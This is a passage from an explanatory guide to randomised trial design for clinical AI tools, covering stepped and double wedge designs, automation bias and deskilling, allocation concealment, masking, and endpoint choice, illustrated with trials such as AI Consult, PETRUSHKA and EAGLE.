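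Changes over time are still the main danger, because most of the control data come from early in the trial and most of the intervention data from late in it. Suppose four hospitals take part over five periods, with one switching to the tool at the start of each period from the second onwards. The tool has no effect on mortality, but mortality is falling at every hospital for other reasons, from 10% in the first period to 9.5%, 9%, 8.5% and 8%. If the hospitals treat equal numbers of patients in each period, average mortality is 9.5% without the tool and 8.5% with it. An analysis that ignored time would wrongly attribute this difference of one percentage point to the tool. Comparing hospitals only within the same period correctly shows no effect, but it uses less of the data, and no comparison is possible in the last period because every hospital is using the tool.

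The design can also fail if waiting hospitals start copying the new practice, or if managers change the order so that the keenest hospital goes first. It mixes new and experienced users, because the last hospital to switch contributes only beginners while the first has had the tool for most of the trial. If the effect grows or fades with practice, the average effect depends partly on when each hospital switched.

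### When clinicians change as they use the tool

A clinician may distrust a tool in the first week and accept its advice without thinking by the tenth week. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) argue that a single average hides such changes, and propose estimating four effects instead. Each effect compares the average outcome at the same point in the trial, say a clinician's 50th decision, under two histories of tool use. In the table, Y(past, now) is that average outcome, with 1 for decisions made with the tool and 0 for decisions made without it.

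| Effect | Comparison | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global | Tool on every decision so far, including this one, against never | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) |
| Immediate | Tool for the first time on this decision, against never | Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) |
| Habituation | Tool on every decision so far, including this one, against tool for the first time now | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) |
| Skilling | Tool on every earlier decision but not this one, against never | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) |

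Adding the immediate and habituation effects makes Y(0,1) cancel out, so:

global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

For example, suppose clinicians who have never had the tool make 70 correct decisions in 100. Those using it for the first time make 80, those who have always had it make 76, and those who have just lost it make 66. The global effect, which most trials aim to report, is +6. But the immediate effect is +10 and the habituation effect is −4, so the tool helps most when it is new. The skilling effect is also −4, so clinicians who lose the tool do worse than if they had never used it. Few trials measure this kind of "deskilling" from AI, although many people fear it.

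If a tool does harm at first and helps later, Wang and Baiocchi recommend simplifying the interface or giving clinicians realistic practice before they use it on patients. If it helps at first but the benefit fades, they suggest refresher training, or showing advice only where clinicians are likely to find it useful. They also recommend interviews, because the numbers can't show whether clinicians have started to obey the tool blindly or to ignore it.

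Splitting the global effect into immediate and habituation effects also helps account for changes over time. The global effect may differ between a clinician's 1st and 50th decisions because winter has brought sicker patients, or because clinicians have become more experienced in general. Those changes appear in the immediate effect, while the habituation effect includes only changes caused by earlier use of the tool.

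Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* to estimate all four. Some clinicians have the tool throughout and some never have it. Others gain it at staggered times, as in an ordinary stepped wedge, and the rest start with it and lose it at staggered times. In the third period, for instance, investigators can compare clinicians who have never had the tool with those who have just gained it to estimate the immediate effect, and with those who have just lost it to estimate the skilling effect.

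Wang and Baiocchi also derive the group sizes that minimise the worst-case error. For 103 clinicians, the number in the AI Consult trial, and five periods, their formula gives about 13 who always have the tool, 15 who never do, 44 who gain it and 31 who lose it. The number of clinicians who contribute to the estimate of the global effect falls from 86 in the second period to 28 in the fifth, when only those who never switched still contribute. A trial that gave half the clinicians the tool would use all 103 in every period, but it couldn't separate the other three effects.

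Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials, published between January 2023 and June 2026, in which people made repeated decisions with and without help from an algorithm. Only 51 (19%) examined whether the algorithm's effect changed with use or persisted after it was removed.

| What chance assigned | Trials (of 274) |
| --- | --- |
| The decision-maker, such as a clinician | 189 |
| The single decision, or the patient or other person it concerned | 52 |
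| A group of decision-makers | 11 |
| Nothing (people worked first without the tool, then with it) | 21 |
| Not stated | 1 |

Three-quarters of these trials took place in a laboratory or used written cases, and only 149 concerned medicine, so the table is a poor guide to hospital practice. An AI tool searched for the trials and did the first round of data extraction, and one human reviewer then made 64 corrections to the recorded unit of randomisation. Of the 189 trials that assigned decision-makers, 65 used a crossover, in which the same person works for one period with the AI being tested and for another without it. A simple comparison of the two periods is misleading if people who had the AI first have gained or lost skill by the time they work without it.

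### How far a per-decision trial can be wrong

Wang and Baiocchi work out what happens when a trial assigns each decision separately and clinicians develop automation bias, meaning that they agree with the model more often as they get used to it. The outcome is whether a decision with two options is correct. In a long trial, the estimate differs from the true global effect by:

bias = −(1 − p) × (2a − 1) × β

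Here *p* is the share of decisions made with the tool and *a* is how often the model is right. The carry-over, β, is how much more often a clinician with constant exposure agrees with the model than a beginner does. If the tool assists half the decisions, the model is right 90% of the time and the carry-over is 0.1, the bias is:

−0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.04

The estimate is too low by 0.04, or 4 correct decisions in every 100. If the true effect were 10 extra correct decisions per 100, the estimate would be 6.

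If clinicians always had the tool, their agreement with the model would rise by 0.1. In the trial they have it only half the time, so agreement rises by about 0.05 and the trial misses the other 0.05. Agreeing with the model is right 90% of the time and disagreeing is right 10% of the time, so each extra agreement adds 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 correct decisions on average. The trial therefore misses a gain in correct decisions of about 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04.

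The bias builds up gradually. If each clinician in a trial made 28 decisions, the median in the review, and the influence of past exposure faded by a tenth at each new decision, the average bias would be about 0.026.

Automation bias makes the tool look worse than it is here because the calculation assumes that clinicians defer equally whether the model is right or wrong, and the model is usually right. Real clinicians who overrule a model often have a good reason. If growing deference made them give up those good objections, decisions would get worse with use and the trial would make the tool look better than it is.

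The size of the error also depends on how behaviour changes. If clinicians lose trust each time the model makes a mistake, with a carry-over of −0.1 and the other figures unchanged, the estimate is only 0.004 too high, because a model that is right 90% of the time makes few mistakes. If clinicians instead learn when to trust the model, with a carry-over of 0.1, the estimate is 0.05 too low.

A per-decision trial can be biased and still give an estimate closer to the truth than an unbiased trial, because it has less random error. Every clinician works in both groups, and each decision counts as a separate observation. For example, a per-decision trial with a bias of 0.04 and a standard error of 0.05 has a total error of 0.064, the square root of the sum of their squares. An unbiased trial with a standard error of 0.10 has a total error of 0.10, so its estimate would typically be further from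 the truth.

Wang and Baiocchi used simulations to compare the total error of per-decision trials with that of the stepped double wedge. The table shows roughly how many clinicians the stepped double wedge needed to have the lower total error.

| Size of carry-over | Growing automation bias | Growing alert fatigue | Learning when to trust the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 3,678 | Never in the range tested | 1,247 |
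| 0.1 | 833 | Never in the range tested | 260 |
| 0.2 | 175 | 5,827 | Better at every size tested |

Most trials are much smaller than this, and the median trial in the review had 89 decision-makers. The exact numbers depend on the simulation settings, but randomising each decision is often reasonable for a small trial that only needs the average effect. The drawback is that the confidence interval doesn't account for the bias this design introduces, and enrolling more patients doesn't reduce that bias.

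The calculations assume that clinicians don't influence each other and that the model gives one definite recommendation and never changes. They therefore don't apply to a language model that writes free text, as AI Consult does. If clinicians do influence each other, Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning groups of clinicians or whole sites to the different schedules, which would require a very large trial.

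### A rule for choosing

Investigators should randomise patients unless they can identify a specific source of interference that requires a larger unit. Patients are the right unit if clinicians can't easily apply what they learn from alerts to the control group, or if the alerts go to a separate team with time to spare. If clinicians will learn from the tool and each patient mostly sees one clinician, the clinician is the better unit. If a team shares its patients, the unit should be the ward, and if wards compete for the same staff or beds, it may have to be the hospital. A stepped wedge makes sense when every site will get the tool anyway but they can't all start together. The stepped double wedge suits investigators who have hundreds of clinicians in the trial and want to study how their behaviour changes.

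Even with some contamination, a trial that randomises patients may need fewer of them than one that randomises clusters. If contamination removes 30% of the effect, randomising patients requires about twice as many as it would without contamination (1 ÷ 0.7² ≈ 2.04). If randomising wards would triple the number, the trial that randomises patients is still smaller, although it will understate the effect and the investigators should say so.

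In the ward-alert trial, nurses and doctors share the patients on their ward, so the ward is the smallest suitable unit to randomise. The alert and control wards should have separate rapid-response nurses, because otherwise pages from one group would delay visits to the other.

Whatever unit they randomise, investigators should stratify by site if each site contains several units. This means randomising separately within each site. The AI Consult trial had about six officers per clinic, and Agweyu and colleagues describe no stratification by clinic, which helps to explain why clinics' officers were split so unevenly between the arms. If a coin toss decided each officer's arm, about one clinic in five would have a split of five to one or worse. Stratifying by clinic would have put three of the six in each arm. Investigators randomising wards can also randomise medical and surgical wards separately,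 or pair similar wards and toss a coin within each pair.

The trial also needs enough clusters to make chance an unlikely explanation for the result. With six wards, there are 20 ways to choose the three that get the alerts. Even if the tool did nothing, all three alert wards would do better than all three control wards in one of those 20 allocations, and worse in another. A test based only on how the wards rank therefore can't give a two-sided *p*-value below 0.10, however many patients the wards treat. With eight wards, there are 70 ways to choose four, and the lowest possible *p*-value is about 0.03, but only if every alert ward does better than every control ward. In practice, the two groups' results overlap, so a trial usually needs far more clusters.

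## Concealing the allocation and masking those involved

In the ward-alert trial, staff on an alert ward will know their group as soon as the first alert arrives. Investigators can't prevent that, but they can often hide a patient's group from everyone until the patient joins, and they can usually hide it from the people who measure the outcome.

*Allocation concealment* means keeping the next assignment unknown until a participant has irrevocably joined the trial, so that nobody can steer particular patients into a particular group. *Masking*, also called blinding, means keeping patients, clinicians, outcome assessors or analysts unaware of the group after assignment, so that this knowledge can't change the care or the measurements. A trial can have one without the other. In PETRUSHKA, a trial of an AI tool for choosing antidepressants, a computer concealed each assignment until the patient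 had consented, and the patient then learned which group they were in.

### Concealing assignments with software

If a doctor knows that the next patient enrolled will get AI-guided care, and believes in the tool, they may save that place for someone who seems especially ill. The AI group would then start out sicker. Software can prevent this by drawing the assignment only after it has checked the patient's eligibility and permanently recorded the enrolment.

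The sequence also has to be hard to guess. Many trials randomise in blocks to keep the groups equal in size. If every block of four has two places in each group, a doctor who sees a block start with two AI assignments knows that the next two will be controls. When they randomised clinical officers, Agweyu and colleagues varied the block size among four, six and eight, which makes such guesses unreliable.

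Baseline measurements should come before allocation, but the documents for PETRUSHKA are inconsistent about whether they did. In the University of Oxford's *Participant Information Sheet* (2022), patients complete the first symptom questionnaires before allocation. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Choosing the right antidepressant for people with unipolar depression* (2022), gives that order in its summary and the opposite order in its detailed description. If the questionnaires came after allocation, a GP who knew that a patient would use the tool might have rated the depression as slightly worse at the start, and the patient would later seem to have improved more.

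### Recruiting when the group is already known

Software can't conceal a patient's assignment if staff already know which trial group the clinic or clinician is in. If staff then choose which patients to invite, they can cause *recruitment bias*, a difference in who joins each group.

Suppose treatment fails in 10% of frail patients and 2% of others, and the AI tool has no effect. In the control clinics, 20% of recruits are frail, so the failure rate is 3.6%. Staff at the AI clinics expect the tool to help frail patients most, so they invite more of them. There, 30% of recruits are frail and the failure rate is 4.4%. The tool would appear to do harm only because the AI clinics invited more frail patients.

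In the AI Consult trial, research assistants screened patients and obtained consent before the consultation, so officers did not choose their own participants. Agweyu and colleagues do not say whether the assistants knew which officer a patient would see, or which group that officer was in.

Investigators can look for recruitment bias by comparing how many people each group screened, excluded, invited and enrolled, and how sick the recruits were. In Kenya, the patients' ages, sexes and diagnoses were closely matched. Only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients declined, too few to make much difference however they were divided between the groups. But the assistants ruled out another 6,713 people as ineligible, and the published flow diagram doesn't divide either number by group. After enrolment, the trial lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. Chance alone is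 unlikely to explain this difference, though the uneven spread of clinics may explain part of it. The losses were about 1% of patients, so they would matter only if many of those patients had bad outcomes.

The best protection is to recruit patients before randomising the clinics, but this is impossible when patients walk in with a new illness. Software can instead enrol everyone who meets a fixed rule. In the ward-alert trial, every patient on either kind of ward joins when their score reaches 70.

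Nurses can still influence which patients reach the threshold of 70 by how often they chart vital signs, as they could in the New Jersey evaluation. On alert wards, they might chart more often if they learn that a fast pulse brings help, or less often if they are tired of being paged. The investigators should therefore compare how often nurses in the two groups chart vital signs and how many patients per 1,000 admissions reach the threshold.

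### Who can be masked

| Role | How to mask it | AI Consult trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | Keep the tool out of their sight and give both groups the same information | Masked |
| Treating clinicians | Usually impossible, because they have to act on the output | Not masked |
| Interviewers | Give them a call list that omits the group and the clinician | Masked |
| Adjudicators, who decide whether an event counts | Remove the group and all AI output from the case summaries | Masked for the primary endpoint |
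| Analysts | Label the groups A and B until the analysis is final | Not reported |

Masking patients was important in Kenya because treatment failure included returning to a clinic with unresolved symptoms, and patients decide for themselves whether to return. Participants learned during consent that clinicians would have help from an AI tool, but they never saw its screen. Median satisfaction was the same in both groups, as we would expect if patients couldn't tell which group they were in.

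Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Two members of a panel of six family physicians then reviewed each reported event independently, and a third decided if they couldn't agree. The physicians worked from standard summaries with the allocation removed and did not see the AI's output when classifying the primary outcome.

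Masking analysts matters most when reasonable analyses give different results. In this trial, adjusting for clinic and officer reversed the direction of the main result, and adding patient characteristics moved the odds ratio a little further in the AI's favour, to 0.72. An analyst who knew which group had the AI could end up choosing the analysis that gave the result they hoped for. A trial can mask its analysts and also specify the analysis in advance, which gives the same protection.

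### Whether better notes reveal the group

AI Consult let officers copy suggestions into their notes. A physician who reads many of these notes may come to recognise the model's phrasing, so removing the group label may not keep the physician masked. This is a greater concern for the review of 2,000 sets of notes, where the panel rated the writing itself, than for the primary endpoint, where the panel read summaries based on follow-up data and clinical events.

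Better notes can also change which errors the panel records, even if it doesn't know who wrote them. Treatment failure included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions, which are hard to judge without knowing the patient's symptoms. Suppose officers in both groups miss a diagnosis in 3% of consultations. If the panel spots 60% of these misses with full notes but only 40% with sparse notes, the recorded rates are 1.8% and 1.2%. The tool would appear to have increased missed diagnoses by half, when it had only made them easier to find. The bias can also favour the tool, because an officer can copy a sensible treatment plan into the notes and then not follow it.

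Investigators can test the masking by asking each adjudicator to guess the patient's group and comparing the guesses with chance. They should ask before the adjudicator learns the patient's outcome, since people tend to assume that a patient who did well had the new treatment. They can also have someone rewrite a sample of notes in a standard format and check whether the ratings change. Finally, they can compare the groups on an outcome that doesn't depend on the notes. In the Kenyan trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group went to hospital or died. These numbers are reassuring but far too small to rule out bias in the main result.

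### What can go wrong when clinicians know

Clinicians who know they are testing a new tool may take more care with every patient, and control clinicians may work harder to prove they don't need it. In the Kenyan trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so there was no sign that either group gave patients much extra attention.

More testing is a bigger problem because it produces more diagnoses. Suppose 5% of patients on all wards develop kidney injury. Doctors on alert wards order the blood test for 80% of their patients, and doctors on control wards for 50%. The records will show kidney injury in 4% of patients on alert wards and 2.5% on control wards, so the alerts will seem to damage kidneys. This *detection bias* disappears if everyone has the same test at the same time.

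Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) opens with a case that shows how the same bias could affect AI Consult. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool prompted Njeri to check his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Without the prompt, the boy would have gone home, and a trial with 14 days of follow-up might have counted him as a success. The trial's definition of failure included missed diagnoses, but the panel could count only those that were discovered. This probably made the control group look slightly better than it was.

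Knowing which group a patient is in most influences outcomes that involve judgement, such as a doctor's rating of pain or a decision to send someone home. It can affect whether a patient is alive on day 30 only by changing the care they receive.

### Hidden scores and sham alerts

The ward-alert trial calculates the score on control wards but hides it, as in silent-mode testing before launch. Nurses notice that no pages come, so they aren't masked, but the trial can identify the control patients who would have triggered a page. Agweyu and colleagues instead switched the tool off for officers in the control group, so they had no record of which control patients would have had a red alert. To compare those patients with the red-alert patients in the AI group, they would have to run the model later on saved notes, which may differ from what the officer had typed when the alert would have appeared.

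A *sham alert* goes further by sending control staff an alert without the model's information. The software could page the nurse about randomly chosen patients, as often as on the alert wards. This would separate the effect of the model's choice of patients from the effect of the extra nursing, as would extra visits to patients whom the ward nurses nominate. But nurses would soon notice that most sham pages were pointless, and a sicker patient might be waiting while they answered one. A neutral prompt, such as a reminder to recheck vital signs, is safer. Sham advice from a language model would also have to be harmless, so it could not include deliberately bad suggestions.

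Hiding a high score raises an ethical objection. If a control patient scores 95 and dies that night, the family may ask why the hospital calculated the risk and told nobody. The usual reply is that nobody yet knows whether showing nurses the score helps patients. Control staff still see every vital sign and blood result used in the score and can call for help as before. Hiding the output also protects control patients from the AI's mistakes. In the Kenyan trial, the panel judged 4.2% of the red-alert advice it reviewed to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

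That reply is convincing for a new risk score, especially since the pooled results of ward-alert trials are compatible with both benefit and serious harm. It is weaker for a finding that a doctor could check in seconds, such as a probable bleed on a brain scan. It also fails if anyone on the trial team can see live scores, because that person would find it very hard to justify staying silent about a score of 95. The software should therefore hide live scores from the investigators too.

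One compromise is to reveal any score above 95 in both groups. But if patients with such scores account for 40% of deaths, the trial can no longer show whether alerts would have prevented those deaths.

### PETRUSHKA, where patients can change the endpoint

*Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* (Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues, 2025) describes the PETRUSHKA tool, which the patient and clinician use together. The patient says which side effects they most want to avoid, and the software combines this with predictions based on their symptoms, medical history and other characteristics. It then shows three antidepressants in ranked order, and the patient and clinician choose one. Control patients get whatever the clinician would normally prescribe.

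Andrea Cipriani and colleagues randomised 520 adults at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK, and published the results in *JAMA* in March 2026. Within eight weeks, 41 of 241 patients in the tool group (17%) had stopped taking the antidepressant they started on, compared with 69 of 252 controls (27%), according to HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Persistence in MDD, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*. The adjusted relative risk of stopping was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.88). The trial's lay summary, ISRCTN's *End of Trial Report* (2026), wrongly describes patients in the tool group as "around 40% more likely to continue". About 83% of the tool group and 73% of controls continued, so the tool group was about 14% more likely to do so.

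Patients and prescribers both knew which treatment group the patient was in. The protocol, *Personalise antidepressant treatment for unipolar depression* (Tomlinson, Furukawa and colleagues, 2019), describes the trial as "open-label" and states that masking was impossible because patients and clinicians enter their own preferences. The ISRCTN registry lists it as "single-blind" but does not specify who was masked. It was most likely the central staff who telephoned patients to rate their symptoms at weeks 8 and 24. Such labels are too vague to be useful, so a protocol should state which roles were masked.

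Knowing the allocation could easily have affected this endpoint, because patients and GPs decide whether to stop a drug. A patient who has helped to choose a "personalised" drug may put up with two weeks of nausea that would make someone else quit, and a GP may be slower to replace a drug that the tool recommended. Control patients had volunteered for a trial of personalised treatment and then didn't get it. The information sheet also told everyone that the team would check after eight weeks who was still taking the treatment, and that people were more likely to continue with a drug that suited them.

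A small number of such patients would be enough to change the conclusion. If 10 people in the tool group kept taking their drug only because they knew the tool had picked it, the comparison without that influence would be 21% against 27%, a difference that chance could explain.

The two groups also took different drugs, so expectation may not explain the whole effect. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports that the tool group most often took mirtazapine, escitalopram and vortioxetine, while controls mostly took sertraline, citalopram and fluoxetine. Fewer patients in the tool group stopped because of side effects (22 against 39). This is consistent with the tool having found drugs that suited them better, but patients' expectations can also affect that count.

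The symptom scores are harder to interpret. The groups did not differ at eight weeks. At 24 weeks, patients in the tool group rated their own depression and anxiety as milder, but Psychiatric Times reports no difference on the other secondary measures apart from quality of life, including depression and anxiety scales scored by an observer. If the observers were masked, the benefit appeared only in scores given by people who knew which group the patient was in, which is what expectation would produce. Huneke and Fusetto Veronesi's review of psychiatric trials describes evidence that expectations can influence how patients respond to treatment. But *JAMA*'s summary, in Scimex's *Online tool helps people pick the right antidepressant for them*, warns of a large amount of missing data as well as the lack of masking, so there may have been too few observer scores to detect a difference.

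For a health service, some of this influence is part of what the tool offers, because patients in ordinary care will also know that they helped to choose. But the disappointment of control patients exists only in the trial and makes the tool look better than it is.

Cipriani told HCPLive, in *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, that the PETRUSHKA trial can't separate the effect of better drug matching from that of shared decision-making, and that the next trial will be double-blind. One way to do this would be to have every patient state their preferences and see three ranked drugs. For half of the patients, the ranking would use the model's predictions. For the other half, it would use only each drug's average results and the patient's preferences. Neither the patient nor the GP would know which ranking they had, so a difference in how many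 patients stopped treatment would come from the predictions.

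## Choosing the primary endpoint

Part of the difficulty with PETRUSHKA came from its endpoint, because the patients and GPs who decided whether to stop the drug also knew the allocation. The *primary endpoint* is the one outcome, measured at a stated time and in a stated way, on which a trial's main conclusion and sample size rest. Before settling on one, investigators should check that:

- it matters to patients, or reliably predicts something that does
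- the workflow can change it within the follow-up period
- they can measure it in the same way in both groups
- it happens often enough for a trial of realistic size to detect a change
- the intervention doesn't alter it by definition, simply by working as designed.

Death within 30 days, the endpoint of the ward-alert trial, does well on all five checks. Prompt treatment can prevent some deaths within days, and official records count deaths the same way on alert and control wards. Patients whose score reaches 70 are also sick enough that deaths are fairly common. Most other endpoints are weak on at least one check, and the last is the easiest to overlook.

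### When the alert itself causes the endpoint

A transfer to intensive care looks like a natural measure of harm, since patients go there when they get worse. But the rapid-response nurse can also arrange a transfer, and an early one may save the patient. Suppose the ward-alert trial produced these results:

| Per 1,000 patients whose score reached 70 | Control wards | Alert wards |
| --- | --- | --- |
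| Moved to intensive care | 150 | 200 |
| Died after moving there | 40 | 45 |
| Died without moving there | 40 | 23 |
| All deaths | 80 | 68 |
| Died or moved to intensive care | 190 | 223 |

The alerts save 12 lives per 1,000 patients. But the rate of "death or transfer to intensive care" rises from 19.0% to 22.3%, so investigators using that endpoint would conclude that the alerts did harm. In the CONCERN trial, units that used the system also had more unplanned transfers and fewer deaths. Counting extra transfers as a success would be no better, because a model that flagged healthy patients could also increase transfers.

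Cardiac arrests on the ward have the opposite problem. If the nurse moves a patient to intensive care and their heart stops there, the ward's count improves but the patient is no better off. Investigators can fix this by counting arrests anywhere in the hospital. Death also needs a careful definition, because hospital deaths fall if the workflow leads doctors to send dying patients home or to a hospice sooner. PRECISE counts only hospital deaths, which is reasonable for an alert about drip fluid because the choice of fluid is unlikely to change where people die. The ward-alert trial should also count deaths after discharge.

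### Clinical and process endpoints

A *clinical endpoint* directly measures what patients care about, such as whether they die, have a stroke or still have symptoms. But serious events are often rare, and most have causes that the AI can't influence, so the trial usually has to be large.

A *process endpoint* measures the care given, such as a correct prescription or a completed test. Care changes sooner and more often than patients' outcomes do, so a smaller trial can detect the change. A process endpoint is a good choice when earlier research has shown that the care helps. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* tested software that looked for a blocked artery on brain scans and sent an alert to the stroke team's phones. The trial measured how quickly patients had a thrombectomy, a procedure to remove the clot. Brain tissue dies while the artery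 is blocked, so a faster procedure is very likely to help.

The link between process and outcome is often uncertain. *Integrating artificial intelligence into venous thromboembolism care* describes a randomised trial by Huang and colleagues of 19,785 hospital patients. Software recalculated patients' risk of blood clots every six hours and texted staff about those at high risk. The share of patients who received appropriate preventive treatment did not rise, but clots fell by 46%, or 0.23 percentage points. The trial would have found no benefit if appropriate treatment had been its only endpoint. Staff used mechanical prevention and more intensive drug treatment more often, which may explain some of the reduction. Chance may also have exaggerated it, because the figures imply rates of about 0.5% and 0.27%, or about 50 clots against 27 if the groups were equal in size.

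The result can also depend on the scoring rule. Suppose a stroke patient should receive five treatments and gets four. The hospital scores 80% for that patient if the rule is an average, and zero if it is all-or-none. Machline-Carrion, Santucci and colleagues (2019) used both rules to test a programme for improving stroke care. The average score did not improve significantly, but the all-or-none score did. Investigators therefore have to choose the rule before they see the data.

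### Finding more disease

A *detection endpoint* counts new diagnoses. An early AI trial that used one was EAGLE, an American study by Yao and colleagues, published as *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021). Ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. A low value often causes no symptoms at first, and treatment can help. The model checked electrocardiograms that patients were having anyway for signs of a low ejection fraction.

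One trial randomised 120 primary care teams, whose 22,641 patients had no history of heart failure. The primary endpoint was a new diagnosis of low ejection fraction (50% or less) within 90 days. It occurred in 2.1% of patients whose teams saw the AI result and 1.6% of controls, or about five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients.

Doctors normally confirm low ejection fraction with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* explains that clinicians received an email suggesting this scan after a positive result, and another if they neither ordered it nor gave a reason. The intervention therefore prompted clinicians to order the test that determines the endpoint. Among patients with a positive AI result, 49.6% of the intervention group and 38.1% of the control group had the scan, and 19.5% and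 14.5%, respectively, received the diagnosis.

Among AI-positive patients, scans rose by 30% and diagnoses by 34%, so extra scanning can explain nearly all of the gain in diagnoses. The model did identify patients who were more likely to have the condition. If every diagnosis came from a scan, about 38% of scans in the control group's AI-positive patients found it, compared with 9% of scans in the control group as a whole. EAGLE is good evidence that the workflow finds more disease, but it doesn't show that those patients lived longer or felt better. Some would have been diagnosed a year later anyway, and those with an ejection fraction just below 50% may have had little to gain.

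Later research has mostly repeated the detection result. Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, pooled EAGLE with two other trials and found 36% more diagnoses, or one extra for every 204 people screened. In all three trials, the primary endpoint was a diagnosis. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* notes that neither EAGLE nor a later hospital trial was designed to show a later benefit to patients. Thao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, built a decision model to assess whether EAGLE's screening was worth its cost.

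A detection endpoint is most convincing when early treatment is known to work and both groups have the same confirmatory test. EAGLE could have come closer to measuring benefit by counting patients who both received the diagnosis and started recommended treatment. Trials can also use harder endpoints, such as deaths, which the Taiwanese trial of electrocardiogram alerts measured.

### What AI Consult's composite measured

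With a *composite endpoint*, a patient has had the outcome if any of several events occurs. This gives the trial more events, so it needs fewer patients. The combined figure is easy to interpret if the events are about equally serious and the treatment is expected to affect them all in the same direction.

In the AI Consult trial, Agweyu and colleagues counted a treatment failure if any of these happened within 14 days:

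- the patient returned to primary care with unresolved symptoms
- the patient needed unplanned care at a hospital or emergency department
- a safety event occurred, which could be a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription, a delayed or missed referral, a life-threatening event or death.

This list mixes clinical outcomes with mistakes in care. A child's death counts the same as an adult getting the wrong antibiotic and recovering. Only 31 patients in the analysis went to hospital or died, so at least 165 of the 196 recorded failures were less serious.

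Changes in the components can also cancel out. Suppose that among 1,000 control patients, 12 return with symptoms, 6 suffer an error and 2 go to hospital. Among 1,000 patients treated with the tool, errors fall to 3, return visits rise to 15 and hospital admissions stay at 2. Both groups have 20 failures, so the composite shows no difference even though safety improved. Return visits could also rise because patients get better advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, the earlier study at Penda, found that officers with the tool less often failed to give patients advice and a follow-up plan. A mother who has been told to bring her child back if the fever lasts three days may do so, and the trial would count the visit as a failure. There is no evidence that this affected the Kenyan result, but comparing each component between the groups would help to check.

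The panel could count only the errors that were discovered, so the composite endpoint was closer to a measure of harm than of errors. The tool could therefore have prevented many errors without changing the result.

### Why better notes may not have changed the outcome

The trial found no clear benefit on its primary endpoint, but the physicians who reviewed 2,000 sets of notes rated those from the AI group higher. The odds ratio was 1.74 for an appropriate diagnosis, 1.71 for an appropriate treatment plan and 1.68 for a comprehensive note, all well beyond what chance would produce. If 70% of control treatment plans had been rated appropriate, an odds ratio of 1.71 would mean about 80% in the AI group.

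The earlier study supports the same conclusion. Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians, and researchers from Penda and OpenAI compared visits with and without it, 39,849 in total. Independent physicians reviewing the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. When GPT-4.1 rated the visits instead, the reductions were 19% and 22%, so the measured effect depends on the rater. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

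One explanation for the randomised trial's result is that it recorded too few failures to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues write that failures were rarer than they had expected, but they planned for a rate of 2% in the control group and observed 2.0%. They were optimistic in assuming that the tool would halve that rate. Using only hospital stays and deaths as the endpoint would have made the problem worse, because the trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in them.

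Another explanation is that most of these patients were going to recover anyway. About 60% had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses clear up whatever the clinician writes. In the earlier study, the 16% reduction in diagnostic errors meant one fewer error for every 18.1 visits, which implies that the physicians found an error in about a third of visits without the tool. Yet only about 4% of patients said they were not better.

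Suppose a diagnostic error triples the risk of treatment failure, from 1.2% to 3.6%. If a third of visits contain an error, treatment fails in about 2% of patients, as in the trial. Cutting errors by 16% would lower the failure rate from about 2.0% to 1.9%, or roughly 1.3 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. That is a relative reduction of 6 or 7%, but the trial was designed to detect a reduction of 50%. Although fewer treatment errors would prevent some further failures, even a tool that improved diagnosis as much as the earlier study found could easily have produced a null result. The trial's estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 is larger than this calculation predicts.

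A less favourable reading is that the tool improved the notes more than the care, and the trial's more concrete measures of care support this. Clinical officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults in the AI group and 5.5% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Rates of malnutrition diagnosis in young children also did not clearly differ. However, spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the model cost. Agweyu and colleagues ran that comparison after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparisons.

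They also suggest that 14 days may have been too short to see some benefits. This is plausible for chronic disease, where a missed diagnosis may do no visible harm for years. But the tool did not increase diagnoses of high blood pressure, so it is not clear that a longer follow-up would have shown a benefit for patients with that condition.

The calculation suggests to me that the endpoint was poorly matched to the tool, though the trial can't rule out that the gains were limited to the notes. A better trial would focus on patients whom an error could harm within the follow-up period, such as very young children with a fever, or follow adults with high blood pressure for six months and measure whether their blood pressure comes under control. Either design would support a narrower conclusion. Agweyu and colleagues regard the right primary outcome for a general-purpose tool in primary care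 as an open question.

### Why GOLDEN BRIDGE II could measure strokes and deaths

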